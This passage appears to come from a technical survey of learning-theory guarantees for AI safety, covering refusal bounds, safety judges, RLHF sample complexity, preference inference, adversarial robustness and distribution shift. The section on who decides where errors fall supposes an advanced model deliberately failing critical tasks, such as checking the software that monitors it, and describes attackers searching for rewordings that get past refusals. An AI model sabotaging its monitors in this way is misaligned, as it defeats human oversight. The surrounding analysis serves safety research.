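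A developer can reduce the number of examples needed by first finding the direction on separate data. The direction then doesn't count towards the size of the update, just as the pretrained weights don't, and the update is a single number for how strongly to apply the direction. If that number is stored in 16 bits, learning it takes only about 1,000 examples.

However, moving activations along this direction only makes a model more or less inclined to refuse. To refuse the right requests, a model must also recognise harm. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction made a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful. This supports the idea that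 fine-tuning can connect an existing judgement to an action, but it does not show how many bits the judgement takes.

One direction may not fully account for refusal either. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that affect it. Other researchers have looked for the weights responsible. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusal to the network's middle blocks and to its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Boyi Wei and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 3% of a chat model's weights are critical to safety. In a model with seven billion weights, that is 210 million, so knowing where a behaviour is stored does not by itself provide a short description of it.

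Most of these studies used models that had already been through safety training. They show that a short change can switch refusals off, which is consistent with experiments in which a single example restored refusals that fine-tuning had removed. The studies do not show that an equally short change would teach a pretrained model when to refuse.

### Bounds for safety judges

The calculation that comes closest to a bound for a safety behaviour is for judges, which are models that check another model's responses. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) calculates compression bounds for five judges on four benchmarks. Each judge reads a prompt and a response and decides whether the pair is safe. The bound limits how often the judge is wrong, provided that the prompts and the model that writes the responses stay the same.

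One study used a version of TinyLoRA to adapt judges such as Llama Guard, which can already recognise unsafe content. In one configuration, the update consisted of one two-bit number for each of 32 layers. Each layer also had a 16-bit scale for converting its number back to a weight, so the scales took up 512 of the 576 bits. Sharing one scale among all the layers reduced the total to 80 bits and gave the tightest guarantee in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. The bounds were non-vacuous and often tight, and they depended more on the size of the update than on the size of the judge.

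Lamb and colleagues also used a sharper formula than the square-root one, which helps most when training errors are rare. Suppose an 80-bit update makes no mistakes on its training examples. Their formula guarantees an error of at most 1% with about 7,100 examples, while the square-root formula needs about 340,000. This is the same difference as between the realizable and agnostic cases in PAC learning.

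A prompt can also serve as the hypothesis, with a language model's probability for the prompt as its weight. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used this method to find prompts for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a probability equivalent to a description of about 25 bits. With 160 examples, the bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, chosen only for accuracy, made fewer mistakes on the training examples but had a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound.

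No one appears to have published a figure of this kind for a chat model's own refusals, or for whether it invents facts or sabotages its operators. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on a safety-training loss, but uses it to explain why a training method should generalise. It also assumes that the loss is locally convex in the directions that matter for safety.

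In principle, the theorem by Zhu and colleagues covers refusals. A developer could give a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Refusals can't be checked exactly the way mathematics can, so the reward would have to come from annotators or a judge, and their mistakes would add to the gap.

### What the guarantees leave out

Compression bounds, like PAC guarantees, limit average error, so a model can satisfy them and still fail on rare prompts. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, a model that never refuses can still meet a guarantee of 90% accuracy. Sampling harmful prompts separately helps with this, but the model could still fail on a request that makes up one millionth of the harmful prompts.

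The guarantees also stop applying when the distribution changes. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three domains. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, but the student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below the original model's. They could calculate these bounds only because they had labelled problems from the new domains. Each bound was in effect a test of a finished model, so the size of the update no longer mattered.

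Even on the original distribution, an ordinary test gives a stronger guarantee than a compression bound for the same number of examples. Showing that the error is below 1% takes about 300 fresh prompts if the model makes no mistakes on them, whereas the compression bound needs 7,100 training examples for an 80-bit update. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) acknowledges that an ordinary test also outperforms its own bound, which counts the features active inside a model instead of the model's compressed size. The advantages of a compression bound are that the developer can train on every labelled example and that the bound offers an explanation of why the model generalises.

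Finally, the guarantee covers only the compressed model. Rounding the weights can change a model's answers, and Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that a tight bound for the altered model need not imply much about the original. This is not a problem if the developer deploys the compressed model.

Otherwise, the developer can measure how often the compressed and original models disagree. Bazinet and colleagues add an upper limit on this rate to the compressed model's bound, which gives a guarantee for the original. The measurement needs fresh prompts but no labels. For an image classifier with a test error of 5.8%, the bound was 35%. For GPT-2, trained to classify product reviews, the measured loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, on a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. Than and Phan bound the original model's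 error directly, by dividing the possible inputs into regions and counting the training examples in each. They obtained a bound of about 30% for an image model with an error of 20%. When Bazinet and colleagues applied the same approach to two smaller image classifiers, the bounds were 87% and 91%, while guessing would give an error of 90%.

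## How much human preference data is needed

For many behaviours, nobody can write a program that scores a response, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer. Under the standard assumptions, the number of comparisons developers need is proportional to the number of features the reward depends on and inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error. It also depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the differences that matter.

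Learning from human comparisons can fail in three ways. There may be too few comparisons, which more data will fix. The comparisons may leave out the relevant cases, and the model then needs comparisons that cover them. Or people's choices may fit several incompatible accounts of what they want, and no comparison can show which account is right without an assumption about how people make mistakes.

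### From choices to a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

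A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

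In the last step, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Under this penalty, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(ηr), where r is the reward model's score and a larger η means a weaker penalty (Cho and Sun, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*). Suppose a model gives a nerve-agent recipe 0.1% of the time and otherwise refuses, and the reward model wrongly scores the recipe 1 point above the refusal. The recipe's probability rises to 0.27% with η = 1 and to 96% with η = 10.

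### The typical guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how the error depends on the number of comparisons, n. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, such as the numbers in the last layer of a pretrained model. The error is the average amount by which the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. For a suitably cautious learner, with probability at least 1 − δ,

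error ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n) × coverage term

They also proved that, for any method, there is some problem of this kind on which the error is at least of order √(d/n) times the coverage term. Doubling the coverage term or halving the target error therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed. If C is 1, a model with 4,096 features needs about 1.6 million comparisons for an error of 0.1 when the coverage term is 2, and about 41 million when it is 10.

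C depends on how far apart the rewards for two responses can be. If annotators are nearly unanimous, their choices show which response is better but little about how much better. In the proof, allowing reward differences large enough for 95% agreement, instead of 73%, raises the sufficient number of comparisons about 17-fold. Cho and Sun show that protecting the privacy of the people whose prompts and choices appear in the data adds a separate term to the error, which further increases the data needed.

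The coverage term is √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the difference between the average features of the best policy's responses and those of a fixed reference response. The matrix Σ measures how much the comparisons vary in each direction. It is the average of zzᵀ over all comparisons, where z is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a comparison. The coverage term is large when the best policy differs from the reference in directions where the comparisons vary little.

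### A dangerous response missing from the data

Suppose responses have two features, detail and danger, and people's true weights for them are +1 and −5. In every comparison, annotators choose between a detailed harmless answer and a brief harmless one. The model then receives a request for a nerve agent and can either refuse, with features (0, 0), or give a detailed recipe, with features (1, 1). The true reward is 0 for the refusal and −4 for the recipe.

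Every comparison has a feature difference of (1, 0), so a billion of them would determine the weight for detail almost exactly but give no information about the weight for danger. If the learner leaves that weight at zero, the recipe gets a reward of 1 and scores higher than the refusal.

Suppose the two responses differ only in danger in a share p of the comparisons, and only in detail in the rest. If x is the difference between the recipe and the refusal, the coverage term is √(1/(1 − p) + 1/p).

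| Share of comparisons that vary danger | Coverage term | Comparisons needed, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 25 times |
| 0.1% | 32 | 250 times |
| None | Infinite | No number is enough |

When only 0.1% of the comparisons cover the relevant case, the developer has too few of them but will eventually get enough by collecting more of the same mixture. This does not work when none of the comparisons cover that case.

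Preference data needs to cover the relevant features, but annotators don't need to see the exact responses the model should learn to give or avoid. For example, comparisons about explosives could teach the model to avoid giving nerve-agent recipes, provided it represents the danger of both with the same feature.

### Greedy and pessimistic learners

A greedy learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward. A pessimistic learner scores each response by the lowest reward it gets under any set of weights that is statistically compatible with the comparisons. Some compatible weights penalise danger heavily, so in the example above the pessimistic learner refuses.

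Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show the difference between the greedy and pessimistic learners with four responses whose true rewards are −1, −0.9, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two worst responses. The remaining one compares the responses worth −1 and 0, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the annotator has a 27% chance of picking the worse one. When that happens, the fitted rewards favour the two worst responses. The greedy learner's expected error therefore stays above 0.1 however many more comparisons of the two worst responses the developer collects. The pessimistic learner's error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The best response never appears in a comparison, but its reward depends only on the feature that distinguishes the two worst responses, so the data cover it well.

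Zhu, Jordan and Jiao connect this result with a 2022 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues, who saw the true reward rise and then fall as they optimised a policy against a learned reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

Much of the later theory concerns which responses the data must cover. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how researchers weakened the requirement from covering every policy to covering a single good one. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the guarantee for a greedy learner requires data that covers every policy it might choose, while the guarantee for a pessimistic learner requires coverage of only the best policy. But the pessimistic learner must know the policy that produced the data. It also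 needs an upper limit, set in advance, on how badly its reward models can approximate the true reward, and this worst-case limit may be too crude to be useful.

Pessimism also fails if the data do not cover the best response. A pessimistic model might refuse an unfamiliar but harmless request for the same reason that it refuses to give the recipe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem about learning from a fixed dataset of actions and rewards. If the data never include something that the best policy does, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data. For comparisons, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on both coverage and dimension. The bound also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy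 on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

### How coverage, structure and accuracy multiply

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results from 2018 to 2025 and finds that nearly all of them have roughly the same form:

number of examples ≈ coverage × structure × (a power of H) × ln(1/δ) / ε²

Structure measures the problem's complexity, for instance by the number of features, and H is the number of consecutive decisions. Steier offers the formula as a way of reading the literature, not as a theorem. The guarantee for comparisons fits the formula, with d as the structure, the square of the coverage term as the coverage, and H equal to 1.

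For fixed datasets, Steier measures coverage by the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the data contain it. If the best policy takes an action 1% of the time and that action makes up one in a million examples, the ratio is 10,000. Because coverage and problem complexity multiply in the guarantee, a simple problem does not make up for poor coverage. Steier notes that with a coefficient of 10,000, the guarantee is vacuous even for a problem with five features.

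A learner that chooses its own comparisons can improve its coverage as it goes, and Steier sets the coverage factor to 1 for such a learner. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest showing annotators the pair of responses whose feature difference the past comparisons cover least. In the two-feature example, annotators would immediately see a pair that differs in danger, and they could judge it without anyone deploying the model.

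In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) design a learner that favours responses with high expected reward, plus a bonus for expected information gain. With S situations, A actions and episodes of length H, its total error over T rounds grows at most as H²√(SAT), so the bound on its average error per round falls as 1/√T. The formula has no coverage coefficient, but S and A are extremely large if every prompt and response counts separately. For such problems, they derive a bound based on a simplified version of the environment.

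Choosing comparisons also works only if the model can produce the relevant responses. If it almost never produces them, the developer has to write some by hand.

### Choosing a response when the reward is unknown

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt and select one. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a learner can do this without being given a reward model. In their set-up, every response is either good or bad, and for almost every prompt, the model has a probability of at least γ of giving a good response. For each training prompt, the learner sees k sampled responses, each labelled good or bad.

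They define the alignment dimension of a set of possible rewards using pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is the largest number of pairs for which, however one picks a winner in each pair, some reward in the set makes every winner good and every loser bad. They prove that selection is learnable exactly when this number is finite.

The alignment dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose a refusal is always acceptable, while an answer is acceptable only on an arbitrary subset of prompts. The VC dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many prompts, so no learner can work out which answers are acceptable. The alignment dimension is zero, because no reward in the set makes a refusal bad. The learner needs no training data because it can pick a refusal if the model has sampled one, and an answer otherwise. The requirement is this low only because refusing a harmless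 question counts as a success.

In general, the method of Hanneke and colleagues trains a comparator on pairs with one good and one bad response, then holds a tournament among the k candidates. If the comparator gets every such pair right, each good response beats all the bad ones, so a bad response can't have the most wins. For an error of ε, it is enough to sample k = ln(2/ε)/γ candidates and to train on a number of prompts of order

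k² × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d is now the alignment dimension and the formula omits logarithmic factors. At 1% error, a model that gives good responses half the time needs 11 candidates, while one that does so 10% of the time needs 53. The weaker model therefore needs about 23 times as much training data. If a model never gives a good response to some kind of prompt, selection can't help at all.

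Hanneke and colleagues also show that two natural methods can fail on problems that the tournament solves. The first method learns which responses are good from the training data alone, then picks a response that the learned rule accepts. In the refusal example, a rule can fit all the training data and still accept every answer to an unseen prompt. The second method is pessimism. Suppose refusing is acceptable on every prompt except one unknown prompt, where answering is acceptable instead. A pessimistic learner may then reject both responses to a new prompt. It is still an open question whether a learned numerical score could replace the tournament.

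### Models that judge their own responses

Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers train a model on its own judgements. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to it.

The starting model's condition number, κ₀, is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. A diffuse model has a high κ₀. For example, if each token of a 100-token response has a probability of at most 90%, κ₀ is at least 38,000. Fu and colleagues count a round of training as a failure on a prompt if the model still gives its favourite response a probability of 50% or less. For the hardest problems, they proved that the failure rate after one round on n examples is at least of order

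√(κ₀ × ln|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce and the formula omits logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to κ₀.

Fu and colleagues also derived an upper bound for many rounds. The part containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and they conclude that a poor starting point stops mattering. The bound as stated does not support this conclusion, because another part grows with 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response on any prompt. The sequence includes the starting model, so 1/c is never smaller than κ₀, and this second part is at least as large as the part that disappears.

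Even without this problem, the guarantee would concern only the model's agreement with itself. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. By the formula for the trained policy, with η = 1, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The rate of compliance rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A model that started out refusing 60% of the time would refuse 96% of the time after three rounds. Adding more examples doesn't change which of these happens, because none of them contains information about what people want.

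### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

Human choices contain information about what people want, but interpreting them requires an assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions and includes every bias and mistake. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so any difficulty in inferring the reward cannot come from too little data or poor coverage.

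For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour.

Comparisons have the same ambiguity. If annotators prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 1 point higher. If annotators instead tend to choose the response they like less, the formula holds with the sign of every reward reversed, and A's reward is 1 point lower. Both accounts predict the same choices for every possible pair, so collecting more comparisons or covering more pairs can't show which is correct.

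Annotators are likely to make some systematic errors. For example, those who can't check a fact may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives the false answer a higher score, and more comparisons of this kind make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

In ordinary learning problems, favouring simple explanations gets around the no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work for inferring human preferences from behaviour when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

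1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward can compute the behaviour from them. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into a useless explanation. For example, the reward could be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This explanation is close to the minimum length.
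3. A few extra instructions also reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The true explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that the true explanation is probably much longer than the useless ones, because it must specify the size of every human bias. They give informal arguments for this and call it a conjecture. Step 3 does not depend on it.

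### Objections and added assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the true explanation is the shortest in some programming language, but choosing that language would require already knowing the true explanation. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the standard useless explanations, but not combinations that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest. It also doesn't exclude the sign-reversed explanation, whose two parts are about as complex as the originals.

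A more practical objection is that people infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. A learner given suitable assumptions could do the same:

| Assumption about the person | What an observer can then infer | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best option | The reward, up to its scale and zero point, from choices in enough different environments | Failing to reach a goal looks like wanting to fail |
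| Errs at random, as in the Bradley-Terry formula | The difference between two rewards, from how often each response wins | Repeated errors in one direction look like preferences |
| Has specific biases, such as short-sightedness | The reward and the strength of each bias together | The person has other biases too |

Knowing how a person reaches decisions can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. Seeing the procedure in her head would show which reward she has, but only if the observer could tell which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

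Some preferences depend on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the responses. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of patients who report pain on a ten-point scale. Two patients with different levels of pain can report the same number, and a model that sees only the number can't tell them apart, however much data it is trained on. Similarly, a nurse and a poisoner might type the same question about a lethal dose. Comparisons of responses to that question can show which response annotators prefer on average, but not which one they would prefer for each person.

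A developer can measure annotators' mistakes instead of relying entirely on assumptions about them. If annotators compare answers to questions whose correct answers are known, the developer can see how often they choose a confident falsehood and correct the reward model accordingly. For questions that nobody can check, this correction works only if annotators make the same mistakes there.

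## When inputs are hostile or conditions change

The guarantees described so far limit a model's average error on prompts from a fixed source. But after training, an attacker can search for prompts on which the model fails, and the source itself can change. Learning theory has results for both situations, but they replace the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution with other assumptions. In the worst case, learning to withstand a known set of alterations takes about as many examples as ordinary learning. For situations unlike any in the training data, more examples like those already in it don't help. The learner has to assume something about how the new situations resemble familiar ones, or ask for help.

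### Who decides where the errors fall

The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute hopes to prove that certain training methods make a model honest. It expects such proofs to guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls when they happen.

Suppose a model must carry out 10,000 tasks with an error rate of at most 1%, and ten of the tasks are critical, such as checking the software that monitors the model. If errors fall at random, the chance of at least one critical failure is at most about 10%. A model that deliberately fails all ten critical tasks and no others has an error rate of only 0.1%, well within the 1% limit.

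An outside attacker can also search for inputs that a model handles wrongly. If 1% of the ways of wording a harmful request get past a model's refusals, someone who tries 300 wordings at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

As one safeguard, UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on a single response. If three responses each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. The benefit disappears if the model makes the same error in all three. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the question of how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases. Another question is whether developers could apply techniques like online training to a model's candidate actions before the model carries any out. Online training, which continues during deployment,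 can reduce the effect of changing conditions, but it limits only the average error and still allows individual disastrous errors.

### Robustness on one distribution

Theorists model an outside attacker by defining a set of alterations the attacker may make to each input. The set might include every image in which no pixel differs from the original photograph by more than a small amount, or every rewording of a harmful request. A classifier's robust error is the probability that a random input has at least one permitted alteration that the classifier gets wrong. The original inputs are still independent draws from one distribution, but the attacker then chooses the alteration.

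Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a simple case in which robustness greatly increases the number of examples needed. Each input is a list of d numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each number is the label times a fixed value, typically about 1 in size, plus random noise of size proportional to d^(1/4). The learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get the weights of a linear classifier. A single training example is enough for 1% error on unperturbed inputs.

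The adversary may change each number by up to ε. A rough calculation gives n, the number of examples the same learner then needs.

1. On a new input, the fixed values contribute about d to the classifier's score in favour of the correct label.
2. The adversary moves every number by ε in whichever direction hurts the score. The total damage is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights.
3. Averaging n examples leaves noise of about d^(1/4)/√n in each weight. When this noise dominates, the damage is about ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n.
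4. The damage is smaller than d only if n is greater than about ε^2 × √d.

Multiplying the dimension by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 100, while ordinary learning still needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε^2 × √d/ln d examples, the expected robust error of any learner is close to 50%. In their proof, the adversary uses only one alteration for each label and can choose it without seeing the trained classifier, so the same number of examples is needed even if the inputs just shift in a fixed, unfavourable direction.

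The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data distribution. In a second distribution, every feature is either +1 or −1 before the adversary alters it. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any small alteration, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks to resist small changes to images. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the network classified all its training images correctly under attack. It was right on about 87% of unaltered test images but only 47% of attacked ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a network trained with a similar method was right on about 90% of attacked test images.

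Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether the classifier's answer stays the same when an input is altered, so only the accuracy part needs labels. A developer could apply this by rewording unlabelled prompts and training a model to treat every version alike. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that complies with every request, including harmful ones, is also stable.

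### Robustness in the worst case

The result for Gaussian data leaves open how much more data robustness requires when the distribution can be anything. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, whatever alterations the adversary may use. However, the learner may have to return a function outside the class, which is called improper learning.

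A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose there are 300 harmful prompts, each with many rewordings. Every rule in the class refuses all 300 prompts as originally written, but wrongly answers 100 rewordings, each of a different prompt. There is one rule for every choice of 100 prompts, and no two rules wrongly answer the same rewording. The VC dimension of this class is only 1.

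Real traffic consists of 200 of the prompts, all equally common, and the correct rule has no holes near any of them. A learner with 100 examples sees at most 100 of these prompts. It can choose a rule without holes near the prompts it has seen, but the rule's 100 holes must then be near unseen prompts. The learner can't tell which unseen prompts occur in real traffic, so on average at least 50 of the holes are near prompts that do. The expected robust error is therefore at least 25%. By combining such classes of every size, Montasser and colleagues built a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

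A majority vote of three rules solves the problem because it has no holes. No two rules share a hole, so at most one of the three is wrong on any rewording. The vote is not in the class, because every rule in the class has 100 holes.

The 2019 general learner also used a vote, but its sample complexity was of order d × d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, defined by swapping the roles of rules and inputs, and it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension.

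Two papers removed the exponential factor in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, did so when some rule in the class is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and extended it to the agnostic case. In both cases, the worst-case number of examples is the same as in ordinary PAC learning, up to a constant factor. For a class with a VC dimension of 20 and a perfectly robust rule, the 2019 bound for 1% error could be as high as 4 billion examples, while the new one is about 2,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

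In the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic learner trains a robust rule on each subset of the m training examples and takes a majority vote. To bound its error, they leave out each example in turn and count how many times the vote of the remaining rules fails.

1. Let q be the number of left-out examples on which the vote fails, and fix one alteration that defeats it for each. At least half of the rules trained without a given example are wrong on its alteration, which is at least a quarter of all the rules.
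2. It follows that at least one rule in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more of these alterations at once.
3. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore be fairly common.
4. A rule is never wrong on an alteration of an example it was trained on. To produce that pattern, a subset must leave out all the examples concerned, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.
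5. Steps 3 and 4 are compatible only if q is at most 60d.

A new example is like one left out of the training set, so the expected robust error is at most about 60d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. If d is 2 × 10^11, the earlier figure for a small language model, bringing this bound down to 1% would take about 1.2 × 10^15 examples.

These results are consistent with the Gaussian example. The class of linear classifiers has a VC dimension of about d, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a number of examples proportional to d. Ordinary learning needed only one example because the Gaussian distribution is unusually easy. An adversary removes part of that advantage but cannot make the problem harder than it already was for the worst distribution.

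Robustness may still require far more computation. Montasser found that on the order of d* training runs are enough, and that some classes need at least d*. With fewer runs, the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20% on some problem, no matter how many examples it has. For linear classifiers, d* is about equal to d, but even d training runs would be infeasible for a language model.

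The learning algorithm also needs a specification of the alterations the adversary can make. A developer can specify small changes to pixels, but nobody can list every rewording, role-play or string of characters that might disguise a harmful request. Allowing every possible alteration doesn't help, because, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro point out, if an adversary can turn any input into any other, the best robust rule always gives the same answer. A model would then have to refuse everything or answer everything. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, answering everything has the lower robust error, 0.5%.

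### Training on one source and deploying on another

A model may also meet unfamiliar prompts without any attacker, for instance when a company releases it in a new country. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced the single distribution with two, one for training and one for deployment. The examples from each are independent draws. For every rule h in the class,

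deployment error of h ≤ error of h on the training source + disagreement gap + λ

Ordinary PAC bounds limit the error on the training source. The disagreement gap is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on training prompts and how often they disagree on deployment prompts. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule can achieve on the two sources. If no rule does well on both, λ is large and the training data may be misleading.

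The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. On deployment prompts, h is wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. Their rate of disagreement on deployment prompts exceeds the rate on training prompts by no more than the disagreement gap.
3. On training prompts, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so the rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

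Adding these together gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The bound can be useless when the sources barely overlap. Suppose all the training prompts are in English and all the deployment prompts are in Welsh, with requests for weapons making up half of each. The class contains four rules:

| Rule | Error in training | Error in deployment | Upper bound on deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
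| Refuse requests for weapons | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse requests for weapons unless they are in Welsh | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Refuse requests for weapons in English and everything in Welsh | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Refuse requests for weapons in English and only harmless requests in Welsh | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rules disagree on every Welsh prompt and on no English one, so the disagreement gap is 100 percentage points. The first rule is always right, so λ is zero. None of the four rules makes any errors in training, so the bound is 100% for each. If only 1% of deployment prompts were in Welsh, the gap would be one percentage point and the bound would be 1%.

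A large network can represent rules like the last one whenever it can tell the two sources apart. Ben-David and colleagues use this to estimate how far apart two sources are without labels, by training a classifier to distinguish them. But with a VC dimension of 2 × 10^11, reducing the estimate's sampling error to one percentage point would take about 3 × 10^18 unlabelled prompts from each source.

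Labelled examples from deployment are a more direct remedy. If a learner minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two sources, with 90% of the weight on deployment, the gap and λ count for only a tenth as much. However, chance fluctuations in a small deployment sample then matter more.

### Learning without a distribution

Online learning makes no assumption about where prompts come from. The learner plays the game described earlier for Littlestone trees, in which an opponent chooses every prompt. Instead of independent sampling, online learning assumes that at least one rule in the class is right in every round and that the learner always finds out the correct answer. A mistake bound is a limit on the total number of mistakes an algorithm can make, however long the sequence and whatever the opponent chooses.

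The best possible mistake bound equals the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the depth of the deepest complete Littlestone tree. An opponent with a tree of depth D can force D mistakes by following it and always announcing the opposite of the learner's prediction. Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than D:

1. Keep every rule that agrees with all the answers so far.
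2. For a new prompt, divide these rules into those that would refuse and those that would comply.
3. Predict the action of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension.

Each mistake eliminates the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the full set, because joining their trees under the new prompt would make a deeper tree than the full set's dimension allows. The dimension of the remaining set therefore falls by at least one with every mistake.

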